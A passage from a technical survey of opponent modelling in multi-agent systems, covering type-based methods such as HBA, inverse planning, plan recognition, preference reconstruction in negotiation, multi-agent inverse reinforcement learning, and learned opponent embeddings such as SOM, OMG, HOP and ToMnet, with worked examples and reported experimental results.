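Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replace the product with a sum of the same probabilities, so that one failed prediction no longer eliminates a type. In this example, the sum converges to the true proportion of each type. But the sum can give the wrong answer where the product gives the right one. If the opponent always plays A and the hypotheses are "always A" and "A or B with equal probability", the sums after ten rounds are 10 and 5. The posterior is two thirds to one third, and it stays there however long the game lasts. With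 the product, the second type's likelihood would be 1/1,024 of the first's after the same ten rounds. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum converges to the right answer if, on average, the types eventually stop overlapping in their actions and stop randomising. Learning agents that explore less over time can meet the second requirement.

Neither formula captures correlations between opponents' types. Suppose two opponents each switch between "always A" and "always B" but never have the same type at once. Separate sums give each of the four combinations a probability of a quarter, although two of them never occur. Albrecht and colleagues' correlated posterior avoids this error by assigning probabilities to whole combinations of types. It converges under the same requirements as the sum but takes more computation. With three opponents and ten types each, the agent must track 1,000 combinations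 instead of 30 separate types.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested HBA with a version of the sum that gives recent rounds more weight, using 427 visitors to a science exhibition in 2012. Each visitor chose either the prisoner's dilemma or rock-paper-scissors and played 20 rounds against HBA and 20 against an algorithm that learns action frequencies. HBA had a few simple types for each game, including tit-for-tat and always cooperate. In both games, HBA earned about the same average reward as the frequency learners.

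But the two algorithms played differently. In over 28 per cent of prisoner's dilemma matches, HBA and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the frequency learner. In rock-paper-scissors, HBA's winning rate was 53.7 per cent and the frequency learner's was 44.0 per cent. According to HBA's posteriors, visitors switched types about every two and a half rounds, which is too fast for the frequency learner to track.

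### Why priors matter after the agent has found the type

The prior over types can affect long-term reward, even though a few observations can move the posterior a long way. In *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. HBA had ten types to choose from, always including the true one. It often identified the opponent within three to five rounds, and usually within 20, but the prior still sometimes made a significant difference to its long-term reward, including in matches of 10,000 rounds.

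The prior matters because it affects the agent's first few actions, which the opponent adapts to. By the time the agent knows the opponent's type, the two players may have settled into a pattern that gives the agent a lower payoff. An agent that plans far enough ahead can sometimes steer play out of that pattern. But planning only somewhat further ahead can make the prior matter more, because the agent then sees differences between the types that make its first actions depend more on the prior.

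The prior that most improved the agent's own reward was deliberately optimistic. It made each type's probability proportional to the tenth power of the reward the agent could earn against that type. If the agent could earn 3 per round against one type and 2 against another, the first would start about 58 times as probable as the second. This prior raised the agent's reward fairly consistently compared with a uniform prior, while concentrating probability on a random half of the types did not. Although the prior contains no information about the opponent's actual type, Albrecht and colleagues suggest that it helps because the agent starts out playing for a good outcome and soon corrects its beliefs if the opponent turns out to be a different type.

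### When no type is right

The posterior compares only the types in the set. If it gives tit-for-tat a probability of 90 per cent, tit-for-tat explains the evidence better than the alternatives, but the opponent may be of a type outside the set.

Wrong types are sometimes harmless. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, an opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent's task is to choose the same action as the opponent once. If the agent's hypotheses are "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", both are wrong but correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then. If its only hypothesis is "right, left, repeated", it expects to succeed in each round but always chooses the opposite of the opponent's action. Albrecht and colleagues call a set of types critical if it can trap the agent in such a loop.

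A more realistic test used a foraging game on a 10 by 10 grid, where three players collect eight pieces of food and some pieces take several players to lift. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave HBA four types with unlimited sight. The other players could see only part of the grid, some of them were learning algorithms, and each had a 20 per cent chance of being a "defective" player that kept changing type. None of HBA's types was correct, but HBA collected all the food in about 83 per cent of games, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for three learning algorithms that did not use types. Its reward per step in completed games was more than double theirs. Six people who played the same games completed all of them, and the best did better than a version of HBA that knew the true types. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attribute this partly to the people's better planning.

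If every type gives zero probability to an action the opponent has taken, HBA has no posterior and plays at random. Giving each type a small chance of error, as in the prisoner's dilemma example, avoids this but doesn't make the types any more accurate. In *E-HBA*, Albrecht and colleagues limit how far the agent relies on the types. Their agent chooses its own policy from a ready-made set by combining each policy's payoff so far with the payoff the types predict for it. The weight on the predictions is a confidence score between 0 and 1. To compute it, the agent takes the probability that a type gave to the observed action in each past round, divides it by the highest probability the type gave to any action, and averages the results over types and rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma example, an expected move scores 1 and a surprising move scores 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Albrecht and colleagues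 acknowledge that the score is flawed, because a type that assigns equal probability to all actions always scores 1.

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy also developed a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis about the opponent during play. At each step, the agent samples an action the opponent might have taken if the hypothesis were true, building an artificial record of play alongside the real one. The agent scores how well each record fits the hypothesis and compares the scores. It repeats this with many more artificial records to learn how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real record differs by more than chance would plausibly produce, the agent rejects the hypothesis and can switch to other types or to a safe default policy.

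The test was often close to 100 per cent accurate on opponents that chose actions from randomly generated probabilities and ignored the other player. Fifty artificial records were enough, even with 20 possible actions. Its accuracy was mixed on opponents that respond to the agent. It generally accepted correct hypotheses, but it also accepted many wrong ones, because the agent's own play never reached the situations in which those hypotheses fail. For example, if an agent always cooperates, the test cannot reject the hypothesis that its opponent always cooperates when the opponent is in fact playing tit-for-tat. Having the agent act at random improved the test's accuracy considerably, but acting at random also loses reward.

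### Types with adjustable parameters

Many behaviours depend on numerical parameters, such as how far an agent can see. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) keep a few types and estimate the parameters of each during play. Using a separate type for each combination of values would require 1,000 types for a behaviour with three parameters and ten possible values for each.

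They tested this in another foraging game with four agent types. Two choose their own targets and two follow other agents, and each has a skill level, a viewing distance and a viewing angle. An agent with the correct parameters for the true type completed 98 per cent of tasks on a 10 by 10 grid, compared with 71 per cent for an agent with random parameters. On a 15 by 15 grid with two partners, the figures were 79 and 41 per cent. The agent often failed because wrong predictions led it to repeat the same useless actions, as in the loops described above.

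Wrong parameters also misled the agent about the type itself. By the end of a task on the smaller grid, agents with correct parameters gave the true type an average probability of 0.975. Agents with random parameters gave it 0.314, not much higher than the 0.25 they started with, yet they still put most of their probability on a single type, often the wrong one.

Albrecht and Stone compared several ways of estimating the parameters. The most accurate method in practice searches for the values that best explain the whole history. Testing ten candidate settings per update took about a second and raised the true type's final probability to 0.482. Testing 50 raised it to 0.574. A faster method, which keeps a separate approximate probability distribution for each parameter, took about 0.05 seconds per update but reached only 0.401. Its estimates of individual parameters were closer to the truth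 on average, but the search more often found the right combination, which mattered more for planning. Updating one type after each observation, instead of all of them, worked about as well with roughly a quarter of the computation.

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not apply to the method when types have continuous parameters. Suppose an opponent plays A with a fixed but unknown probability δ, and the agent starts with a uniform distribution over all values between 0 and 1. In an infinite game, the frequency of A is certain to converge to δ. But the agent assigns probability zero to any exact frequency, so its beliefs violate absolute continuity. This matters little in practice because the agent's estimate still converges to δ, though the agent loses the guarantee about predicting infinitely long sequences of play.

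### Working with unfamiliar partners

Types are especially useful in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must cooperate with partners without having trained or agreed on anything with them beforehand. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and its formal definition to Stone and colleagues in 2010. Methods that train all the agents together don't solve this problem because the designer controls only one agent.

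In 2011, Barrett, Stone and Kraus ran an early test of reasoning over types in the pursuit game, in which a team of predators hunts a prey on a grid. Before each move, their agent simulated the hunt many times, sampling its partners' types according to its current beliefs. It could do well even when its partners' true types were missing from its set of types, as long as the set contained similar ones. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues learned types as decision trees from earlier partners, rather than writing them by hand, and adapted them to new partners.

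Language models can now identify a partner's type. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model observes the partner's behaviour, picks the most likely type from a list and reports its confidence. The agent then plays a policy trained in advance for that type. This takes much less computation than planning against the whole posterior, but the agent has to commit to one type. In the prisoner's dilemma example, an agent that settled on tit-for-tat after three rounds would keep cooperating and so never see evidence that it was wrong.

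*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists two open problems: cooperating with new kinds of partner and with partners that are themselves learning. An agent may also need to decide whether to cooperate at all. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes that partners in this research have mostly differed only in their style of play. If partners can have different goals, an agent needs to know which of those goals are worth helping with, and a black-box type does not contain that information.

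## Inferring goals, preferences and intentions

Instead of choosing among black-box types, a modelling agent can infer what its opponent wants and work out the opponent's behaviour from that.

Suppose the second agent in the foraging game is walking to the northern food and has to go round a wall. Its goal is the northern food. The end of the wall is a subgoal, a state it aims to pass through on the way. Its intention is the goal it has committed to, together with its plan for getting there. Because it has committed to that goal, it may keep walking north even if slightly closer food comes into view. Its reward function might be one point for each piece of food and −0.1 for each step.

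A goal usually takes less evidence to infer than a reward function, but it goes out of date sooner. Once the second agent has eaten the northern food, its old goal no longer helps predict its actions, while its reward function still predicts that it will ignore food 12 steps away, since the trip would give it a reward of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

### Inverse planning

Inverse planning infers an opponent's goal by predicting how an agent would act under each possible goal and comparing those predictions with what the opponent did. The method comes from cognitive science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) as a model of how people interpret each other's actions, and developed it further in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

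It needs a rule that links goals to actions. The usual one is

P(o | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, o; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, o′; g)),

where the sum runs over the opponent's possible actions o′. Q(s, o; g) is the value to the opponent of taking action o in state s and then heading for goal g as well as it can. The number β says how reliably the opponent picks good actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the best action.

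For example, an opponent stands in a corridor with food three steps away on each side, and it can only step left or right. Let β = 1, and let the value of a step be minus the distance that remains to the food it wants. If the opponent wants the left food, a step left leaves a distance of 2 and a step right leaves 4, so it steps left with probability e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or about 0.88. If it wants the right food, it steps left with probability 0.12. The modelling agent initially gives each goal a probability of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, one step left raises the probability that the opponent wants the left food to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98.

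The result depends heavily on β. If β were 0.25, the same two steps would raise the probability that the left food is the goal to only 73 per cent. An agent that overestimates its opponent's reliability will become sure of the goal too early.

Unlike action counts, an inferred goal remains useful when the surroundings change. If a door closes on the left side of the corridor, the modelling agent can recalculate the Q-values and predict that the opponent will look for another way round. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's 2005 model made such predictions for new situations and changed constraints. Inferring goals takes more computation than counting actions, because the modelling agent has to solve a planning problem for every candidate goal.

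The calculation above also assumes that the goal stays the same. In a longer corridor, an opponent might take five steps left, then switch goals and turn back. Each step right cancels only one step left, so the modelling agent would need to see five steps right to return to 50 per cent. It can respond faster if its model lets the goal change. If the model assumes a 10 per cent chance of a switch before each step, two steps right lower the probability that the opponent wants the left food to about 12 per cent.

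Actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) presents a model that infers both together. It assigns a probability to each combination of a goal and a sequence of beliefs, based on how well the combination explains the actions. Suppose the corridor has a small piece of food on the left, which everyone can see, and a large piece that the opponent cannot see. The modelling agent starts by assigning equal probability to the opponent wanting either piece, and to the opponent believing that the large one is on the left or on the right. If the opponent takes two steps left, the probability that it wants the small piece now rises from 50 to only 66 per cent, because it may be looking for the large piece there.

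Some goals concern other agents. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applied inverse planning to games with several agents, to model how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. In a simple representation, a helper's reward function adds the other agent's reward to its own, and a hinderer's subtracts it. The modelling agent then has to plan for both agents, because whether a push up a hill is helpful depends on where the other agent wants to go.

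### Plan recognition

Plan recognition infers the opponent's plan as well as its goal. Many of the methods that Albrecht and Stone survey use a plan library, in which a designer has broken each plan into smaller steps. In a kitchen, for example, making pasta might consist of boiling water, cooking the pasta and preparing one of several sauces. Making tea also begins with boiling water. After seeing a cook boil water, the program keeps both plans as candidates, and it rules out tea once the cook chops tomatoes. If several plans still fit, prior probabilities can help choose between them, as in Charniak and Goldman's Bayesian network method.

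The number of possible explanations can grow exponentially when plans have many levels. Tambe and Rosenbloom's method limits the work by committing early to one plan and trying to repair it when an observation contradicts it. A plan library is also tedious to write and may not contain the plan the opponent is following.

Ramírez and Geffner avoided the library by giving the program a planner and a list of possible goals. Their first version, from 2009, keeps only the goals whose optimal plans contain the observed actions in the right order, so it rules out the true goal if the opponent takes one unnecessary step. Their 2010 version instead compares the cost of the best plan for a goal with the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. In the corridor, the shortest route to the food on the right takes three steps. A route that begins with two steps left takes seven, which is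 four extra steps. The same two steps add nothing to the route to the food on the left. If the probability of a detour falls exponentially with the number of extra steps, with β = 1, the food on the left again gets 98 per cent.

Plans are often less precise than the action models in the previous sections. If the cook can boil the water and chop the tomatoes in either order, the plan doesn't predict which comes first. Most methods also assume that the opponent doesn't know it is being watched. This assumption suits a cook better than a rival, who might take two steps left as a feint. Researchers in a related field, goal recognition design, change the environment so that agents reveal their goals as early as possible. In the foraging game, a designer could move a wall so that the routes to two pieces of food separate at the first step.

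### Reconstructing preferences in games and negotiation

Utility reconstruction estimates an opponent's utility function (much the same as a reward function) from its choices, assuming that the opponent maximises this function. In checkers, for example, a program needs to model how the opponent weighs one position against another, because learning only that the opponent wants to win adds little.

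Carmel and Markovitch modelled a player as a search depth and a utility function. The utility is a weighted sum of features of the position, such as the difference in the number of pieces. If the opponent chooses a move that gains one piece over a move that gains two units of mobility, its weight on a piece must be at least twice its weight on mobility. If it later prefers three units of mobility to a piece, the ratio is between two and three.

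Such reasoning also depends on how far ahead the opponent looks. A player who gives up a piece may care little about pieces, or may have seen a way to win two back. Carmel and Markovitch's method therefore searches for good weights at each search depth, then uses the combination of weights and depth that best describes the opponent's moves.

An opponent's choices are usually consistent with a range of utility functions. Chajewska and colleagues turned an opponent's moves into linear constraints like those above, then used a prior distribution to choose among the utility functions that satisfied them. Gal and colleagues applied utility reconstruction to people playing one-shot games. They modelled each player's utility as a weighted sum of social factors, including fairness and the players' total welfare, so the model could represent a player who gives up money for an equal split.

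These estimates are useful in negotiation. A car buyer who learns that the seller cares more about price than about the delivery date can offer a higher price in return for earlier delivery, and both may gain. Hindriks and Tykhonov defined a finite set of possible utility functions for this kind of negotiation, each with its own weights for the issues and its own way of scoring the options on each issue. Their program updates the probability of each function by Bayes' rule after every bid.

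To infer a seller's preferences from its bids, the program needs a model of how preferences lead to bids. If a seller holds its price through five bids but moves the delivery date by a month, price probably matters more to it than the date, provided that sellers concede first on what they care about least. A seller that knows the program reasons this way could mislead it by pretending to care about the delivery date.

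### Inverse reinforcement learning with several agents

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the usual problem of finding good behaviour for a given reward function. It starts from demonstrations of good behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain them, although several may fit equally well. Early methods assumed that the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Maximum-entropy methods relax this assumption by using the exponential rule from inverse planning, which makes better actions more likely but allows for mistakes.

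When several agents interact, how good an action is depends on what the others do. Suppose an agent walks past nearby food to reach food further away. It might dislike the nearby food, or it might expect another agent to get there first. If it thinks this is 90 per cent likely, and the nearby food is worth 1, going for it is worth only 0.1 on average. Distant food that nobody else wants could be worth more. To infer the agent's reward, an observer therefore needs a model of what the agent expected the others to do.

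One solution is to assume that all the agents are playing an equilibrium, in which each responds well to what the others actually do. The observer then looks for reward functions under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium. This can mislead when the agents have wrong expectations about each other, or when the game has several equilibria.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the problem to something closer to the single-agent case. It learns a separate critic for each demonstrator, which estimates the value of that agent's actions averaged over what the others do:

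Q(s, o) = Σₐ π(a | s) Q(s, o, a).

Here o is the demonstrator's action and a is the other agents' joint action. In the food example, this average is 0.1. The method adapts IQ-Learn, a single-agent algorithm that fits Q-values directly to the demonstrations. The reward is an action's Q-value minus the discounted value of the state the action leads to.

These methods usually work on a set of recorded demonstrations, but a car approaching a junction has to infer another driver's objective in a fraction of a second. *Online Bayesian Learning of Agent Behavior in Differential Games* (2026) deals with agents that move continuously and pursue their own objectives. Its estimator measures how closely the other agent's motion satisfies the conditions for optimal behaviour under each possible objective. It keeps a Gaussian distribution over these objectives, which makes each update fast enough to run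 inside a control loop. The agent uses the spread of the distribution to decide when to be cautious.

A single Gaussian has one peak, so it poorly represents uncertainty about which of two separate destinations an agent is heading for. The best single estimate also works poorly, because it picks one destination even when the evidence for the two is almost equal. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) instead trains a neural network in advance to generate likely objectives from what the agent observes. Drawing 1,000 samples of these objectives during the interaction takes about 7 milliseconds. One version of the planner sorts the samples into two groups and plans for both possibilities.

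### Self Other-Modeling

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to infer goals without writing a planner or collecting demonstrations. In their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), an agent uses its own policy as its model of the opponent, and in effect works out which goal would have led it to act as the opponent did.

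The policy is a neural network with three inputs: the state, the goal of the agent that is about to act, and the goal of the other agent. It outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. The players take turns, and the modelling agent starts by treating every goal on a fixed list as equally likely. It then repeats these steps:

1. It gives the network the state, its own goal and its current guess of the opponent's goal, and samples an action.
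2. After the opponent moves, it runs the same network from the opponent's position. The guessed goal now goes in as the goal of the acting agent, and the modelling agent's own goal as that of the other agent.
3. It compares the network's prediction with the opponent's actual move, using the cross-entropy loss. It holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the scores of the possible goals to reduce the loss, usually ten times per move.
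4. It takes the goal with the highest score as its guess for the next move.

The weights change only at the end of each game, when the agent learns from its reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The second step implicitly assumes that the opponent has already guessed the modelling agent's goal correctly, because the network receives the true goal as input.

Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with three other agents in three games. The first had no model of the opponent. The second used a single network to choose its own actions and predict the opponent's next action. The third had a separate network to predict the opponent's actions and passed that network's internal summary to its policy, much as He and colleagues did in 2016. A fourth agent, which knew the opponent's true goal, gave an upper limit on performance.

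In the coin game, two partners collect coins on an 8 by 8 grid, with four coins in each of three colours. Each partner has a colour of its own, which the other can't see. Both receive the same reward:

(coins of the first colour)² + (coins of the second colour)² − (coins of the third colour)².

If the partners collect four coins of the first colour, three of the second and one of the third, they earn 16 + 9 − 1 = 24. With four, two and two, they earn only 16. Each partner therefore has to find out which of the other two colours is useful and which is harmful.

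The two action predictors were right about half the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing among five actions, but they collected as many harmful coins as coins of their partner's colour. An agent may be able to predict a step west from the positions of the coins without learning which colour its partner is after. SOM collected clearly more of its partner's coins than harmful ones and earned more than all three baselines, though less than the agent that knew the true goal.

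In the competitive recipe game, each player needs the three items in its recipe. The grid holds only two items of each kind and the recipes overlap, so only one player can finish. A player who needs two suns and a star can block a rival who needs two stars and a moon by taking a star early. If the rival instead needs two lightning bolts and a sun, the player should secure the suns first. SOM won about 75 to 80 per cent of games against each of the three baselines, which won 15 to 20 per cent. The agent with the separate action predictor only tied with the agent that had no model. The agent that knew the true goal beat SOM by a large margin, so SOM still lost many games through wrong or late guesses.

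In the door game, either partner can earn the reward for both by reaching its goal behind one of five doors. A door stays open only while the other partner stands on the matching switch. The partner at the switch has to infer the other's goal, while the partner at the door only needs to know its own. SOM again did best on average, but its lead over the action predictors was smaller. An agent has to learn both roles before it can use its own policy to model its partner, and inferring the goal also took more moves than in the other games.

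Across the three games, SOM ended with the right goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. Raileanu and colleagues counted a guess as right only if it stayed right until the end. In the coin and recipe games, 80 per cent of the successful guesses came within the first five moves. In the coin game, increasing the number of adjustments per move from one to five raised performance by 6.9 per cent, but increasing it from ten to 20 added less than 0.45 per cent.

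These results partly reflect the fact that SOM's designers supply the list of possible goals, three to five in these games. The action predictors have to learn that colours or recipes matter. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues object that many environments provide no such information about the opponent's task.

SOM also relies on the opponent being similar to the modelling agent. Suppose the agent always moves vertically before it moves horizontally, while its opponent does the reverse. When the opponent steps sideways towards a coin in another row, the agent will conclude that the opponent wants something in its current row. The experiments didn't test this properly. In the coin and door games the agents learned together, and in the recipe game all of them had first practised making the same recipes. Raileanu and colleagues left opponents with different abilities or reward functions, and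 new opponents at test time, to future work. SOM also takes longer to train than the baselines because it makes repeated adjustments at every move.

### Inferring subgoals without a list

*Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (Yu, Jiang and Lu, 2024) removes the need for a list of goals. Its method, OMG, treats a future state of the game as the opponent's subgoal and represents it as an embedding. Predicting a state can be simpler than predicting the actions that lead to it, because different sequences of actions can reach the same state. For example, an opponent on a grid can move from (0, 0) to (2, 2) by six different four-step routes.

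Yu and colleagues also argue that an agent learns faster from an opponent's subgoals than from its actions because there are fewer combinations to learn. If an opponent has four actions and every sequence leads to a different state, four steps of play contain 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pairs of a state and an action. With G possible subgoals, they contain at most 4G pairs of a state and a subgoal, which is fewer than 340 as long as G is below 85. In a small grid game where the agent was told either the opponent's true goal or its true next action, the Q-values developed faster with goals. Because the agent didn't have to infer either one, this result doesn't show that goals are as easy to infer as actions.

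Most games don't provide labels for the opponent's subgoals, so OMG has to produce its own training data. For each moment in a recorded game, it selects one of the states that followed within the next few steps. In cooperative games it selects the state most valuable to the modelling agent, and in games where interests may conflict it selects the least valuable. A pretrained network turns the selected state into an embedding, and a second network learns to infer this embedding from the history up to that moment.

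The modelling agent learns Q-values that depend on the state, the subgoal and its own action. Early in training, it mostly uses the subgoals chosen in hindsight, because the inferred ones are still unreliable. It gradually switches to the inferred subgoals, which are the only ones available during play.

Yu and colleagues compared OMG with methods that learn from the opponent's actions and with agents that have no opponent model. In a foraging game on an 8 by 8 grid, OMG scored about the same as the action-based methods but finished in fewer steps, because it wasted less time on food the opponent was about to take. In a game where three predators chase one prey, it scored higher. They also tested cooperation with unseen partners in StarCraft battles, averaging the results across 30 partner policies. The version of OMG that chooses the best states won more often than all the baselines, while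 the version that chooses the worst did only about as well as an agent with no model.

The method of choosing subgoals matters. In the foraging game, picking a random state from the next few steps worked less well, as did always picking the first or the third. Looking only one step ahead makes OMG similar to action prediction, while looking ten steps ahead lowered performance because the agent could skip important states.

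However, OMG's subgoals may not be what the opponent wants. OMG chooses them using the modelling agent's own value estimates, so the training data contain no estimate of how much the opponent values a state. In the foraging game, the share of inferred states that the opponent later reached rose during training but stayed below 20 per cent. Yu and colleagues point out that such predictions are hard to check because the agent's response can change what the opponent does next. OMG may therefore help mainly by alerting the agent to good or bad situations ahead. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues criticise it for replacing one fixed definition of intention, the next action, with another. OMG also uses the full state of the game, whereas Petran and Edelkamp infer destinations from partial observations.

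### Goals that vary within and between games

HOP, the method introduced in *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), returns to a list of goals but learns how opponents pursue each one. It defines a goal as a set of states, such as all the states in which an agent has caught a hare. An agent's goal at any moment is the first of these sets that it goes on to reach. This makes it possible to label goals after a game, but an agent that chases a stag and then settles for a hare is labelled as having wanted the hare all along.

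From these labels, a neural network learns to predict an opponent's actions given the state and its goal. During a game, HOP uses the predictions to update its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule. Between games, it updates the belief it will start the next game with:

new starting belief = α × old starting belief + (1 − α) × last game's goal,

where the last term is 1 for the goal the opponent pursued and 0 for the others. With α = 0.8, an agent that begins 90 per cent sure that its partner hunts stags will be only 46 per cent sure after three games in which the partner hunts hares. HOP chooses its actions by sampling goals and searching ahead, much as type-based planners do with types.

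Huang and colleagues tested this in a stag hunt with four players. Catching a stag takes at least two players, who share 10 points, while a player can catch a hare alone for one point. They also used a snow-clearing game in which each cleared drift benefits everyone, but the game penalises only those who clear it. In each test, one agent had 2,400 steps to adapt to three unfamiliar players, and its score was based on its reward over the last 600 steps.

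The most useful comparison is between HOP and a version that uses the same planner but predicts actions without inferring goals. Both were tested in three games (two forms of the stag hunt and the snow-clearing game) with six kinds of players in each. HOP scored higher in 17 of the 18 cases, though some of the differences were small. On a scale where an ideal reference agent scores 1, HOP scored 0.78 in the snow-clearing game with players that learn by anticipating how others will learn, and the version without goals scored 0.31. HOP scored lower only in the snow-clearing game with players who always cooperate, where it scored 0.48 and the other version scored 0.67.

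Inferring goals did not always work better than following a learned policy that already suited the other players. In the stag hunt with a single stag, HOP scored 0.51 alongside three players that only hunted hares. An ordinary reinforcement learner with no model of the others scored 1.00, because it had already learned to hunt hares. HOP had trained with partners that mostly hunted stags, so it began with the wrong belief and had to correct it during play.

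HOP still needs someone to define the possible goals for each new game. Huang and colleagues suggest that future systems could find these goals automatically. They also note that none of the players in their tests behaved much like a person.

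## Learned representations of opponents

A network can also learn to represent an opponent as a vector, called an embedding, without a predefined list of possible types or goals. This network, the encoder, takes the history as input and outputs the embedding, which the modelling agent's policy receives along with the current observation. The policy can then learn to respond differently to different embeddings.

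In the foraging game, two positions and one opponent action take five numbers per step, so 50 steps of play take 250. The embedding might have only ten, so the encoder has to discard most of this information, and the training loss determines what it keeps. Usually a second network, the decoder, predicts something about the opponent from the embedding. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's errors, so the encoder tends to keep details that help the decoder make its predictions.

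Suppose there are three opponents. A and B both want the nearest food, but A moves vertically before it moves horizontally, while B does the reverse. C moves like A but always wants the northernmost food. If the decoder has to predict the next action, the embedding must encode both the route and the food, since both affect the next step, and it then describes a habit. If the decoder has to identify the opponent, the embedding resembles a type and can encode any consistent difference between the three, even how they move once the food has gone. If the decoder has to predict which food the opponent is after, A and B can share an embedding, which then resembles an intention.

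*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to predict intentions in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The network outputs a probability for each intention on a fixed list, such as picking up an onion from the pile. It learns from labels that the game supplies, so a person still has to define the list of intentions.

The training data matter as well as the loss. *Before We Act* (2026), which concerns teams of robots, points out that two teammates may act alike in all the recorded data but respond in opposite ways to something new. An encoder trained to predict the recorded actions need not represent them differently. The paper therefore compares paired runs. In one, the teammate reacts to the agent's new action, and in the other it replays its earlier behaviour. The difference in outcome measures the value of the teammate's reaction,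 and another network learns to predict that difference from the embedding.

### An opponent network beside a Q-network

He and colleagues built an early system of this kind for the soccer game described in the first section. Their Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON) has a Q-network, which takes the positions of the players and the ball as input, and an opponent network, which takes a summary of the opponent's behaviour. The researchers chose the contents of the summary by hand, and much of the compression therefore happens before the data reaches the network. The summary includes how often the opponent has made each of five kinds of move, such as approaching the agent or standing still, its latest move, and how often it has taken the ball from the agent.

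They joined the two networks in two ways. The simpler one, concatenation, puts the two networks' hidden representations side by side and lets the remaining layers compute Q-values from both. The other is a mixture of experts. Several small networks, the experts, each estimate Q-values from the state, and a gate uses the opponent representation to decide how much weight each expert gets:

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a),

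where the weights wᵢ sum to one. Suppose one expert values a defensive move at 0.6 and another values it at 0.1. If the gate gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined value is 0.55. The formula has the same form as an average over the opponent's possible actions, with the experts standing for different ways the opponent might play. Nobody assigns a strategy to each expert, so the network has to work out a useful division during training.

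Neither version needs a decoder. The opponent network can learn entirely from errors in the Q-values, in which case it keeps whatever helps predict the agent's own reward. He and colleagues also tested extra supervision that trained the network to predict either the opponent's current action or its type (attacking or defensive mode). The table shows the average reward per game over the last ten rounds of training.

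| | No extra labels | Action labels | Type labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent network | 0.616 | – | – |
| Concatenation | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.669 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.672 |

Adding the opponent network produced most of the improvement. Labels raised the concatenated version's reward by about 0.01 and slightly lowered the mixture's. He and colleagues suggest that the mixture already groups opponents in the way that best predicts reward, and that the labels may require a different grouping. Varying the number of experts from two to four made no significant difference.

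The experiment gives little reason to prefer either action labels or type labels. The opponent had only two modes and followed fixed rules in each, so the mode and the positions would give a network most of the available information about the next action. The two kinds of label would differ more with opponents whose types were less predictive of their individual moves.

### Character and mental state

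Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, split the description of an agent into two embeddings. Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. The system, ToMnet, only watches other agents and predicts what they will do. It has three parts:

1. The character net reads the agent's past episodes, turns each into a vector and adds the vectors up. The resulting character embedding describes what stays the same from one episode to the next.
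2. The mental-state net reads the current episode so far, along with the character embedding, and outputs a mental-state embedding.
3. The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state. It predicts the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit.

ToMnet uses meta-learning, training on many different agents so that it can model a new one from a few observations. The network's weights encode what the agents have in common, and each embedding encodes what is particular to one agent.

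In one experiment, agents moved around 11 by 11 grids with random walls and four objects, and each agent had its own fixed reward for each object. Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers and found that agents with the same favourite object had similar embeddings, even when the network was trained only to predict the next action. This is probably because the layout changed in every episode, so a preference for the blue object would predict an agent's actions much better than a tendency to step east. Training on action prediction alone can therefore produce an embedding that resembles a goal, provided that the training situations vary enough.

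The embeddings were harder to read when the population was more varied. This population contained blind agents, agents that could see nearby squares but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. It needed larger embeddings, of eight numbers, in which the researchers could find no clear structure. After they added a penalty on the amount of information in the embedding, some of the numbers showed the kind of agent and others its favourite object. The agents without memory also split into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following the wall on its left and one that followed the wall on its right.

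ToMnet's best-known result is on a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether children understand that others can hold false beliefs. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands false beliefs will say that Sally will look in the basket. In the grid version, an agent sees its favourite object, walks away to reach a subgoal and then comes back. While it is away, the objects may swap places. ToMnet is given the whole grid as input, but the agent sees only the 5 by 5 area around itself, so it notices a swap only if it happens nearby.

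ToMnet correctly predicted that an agent would change course after a swap it could see and head for the old location after a swap it could not see. The distinction was not sharp, since ToMnet predicted that distant swaps would also have some effect on the agent's next step. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it inferred how far each could see from its past behaviour. Its predictions followed the same pattern even when its training included no swaps.

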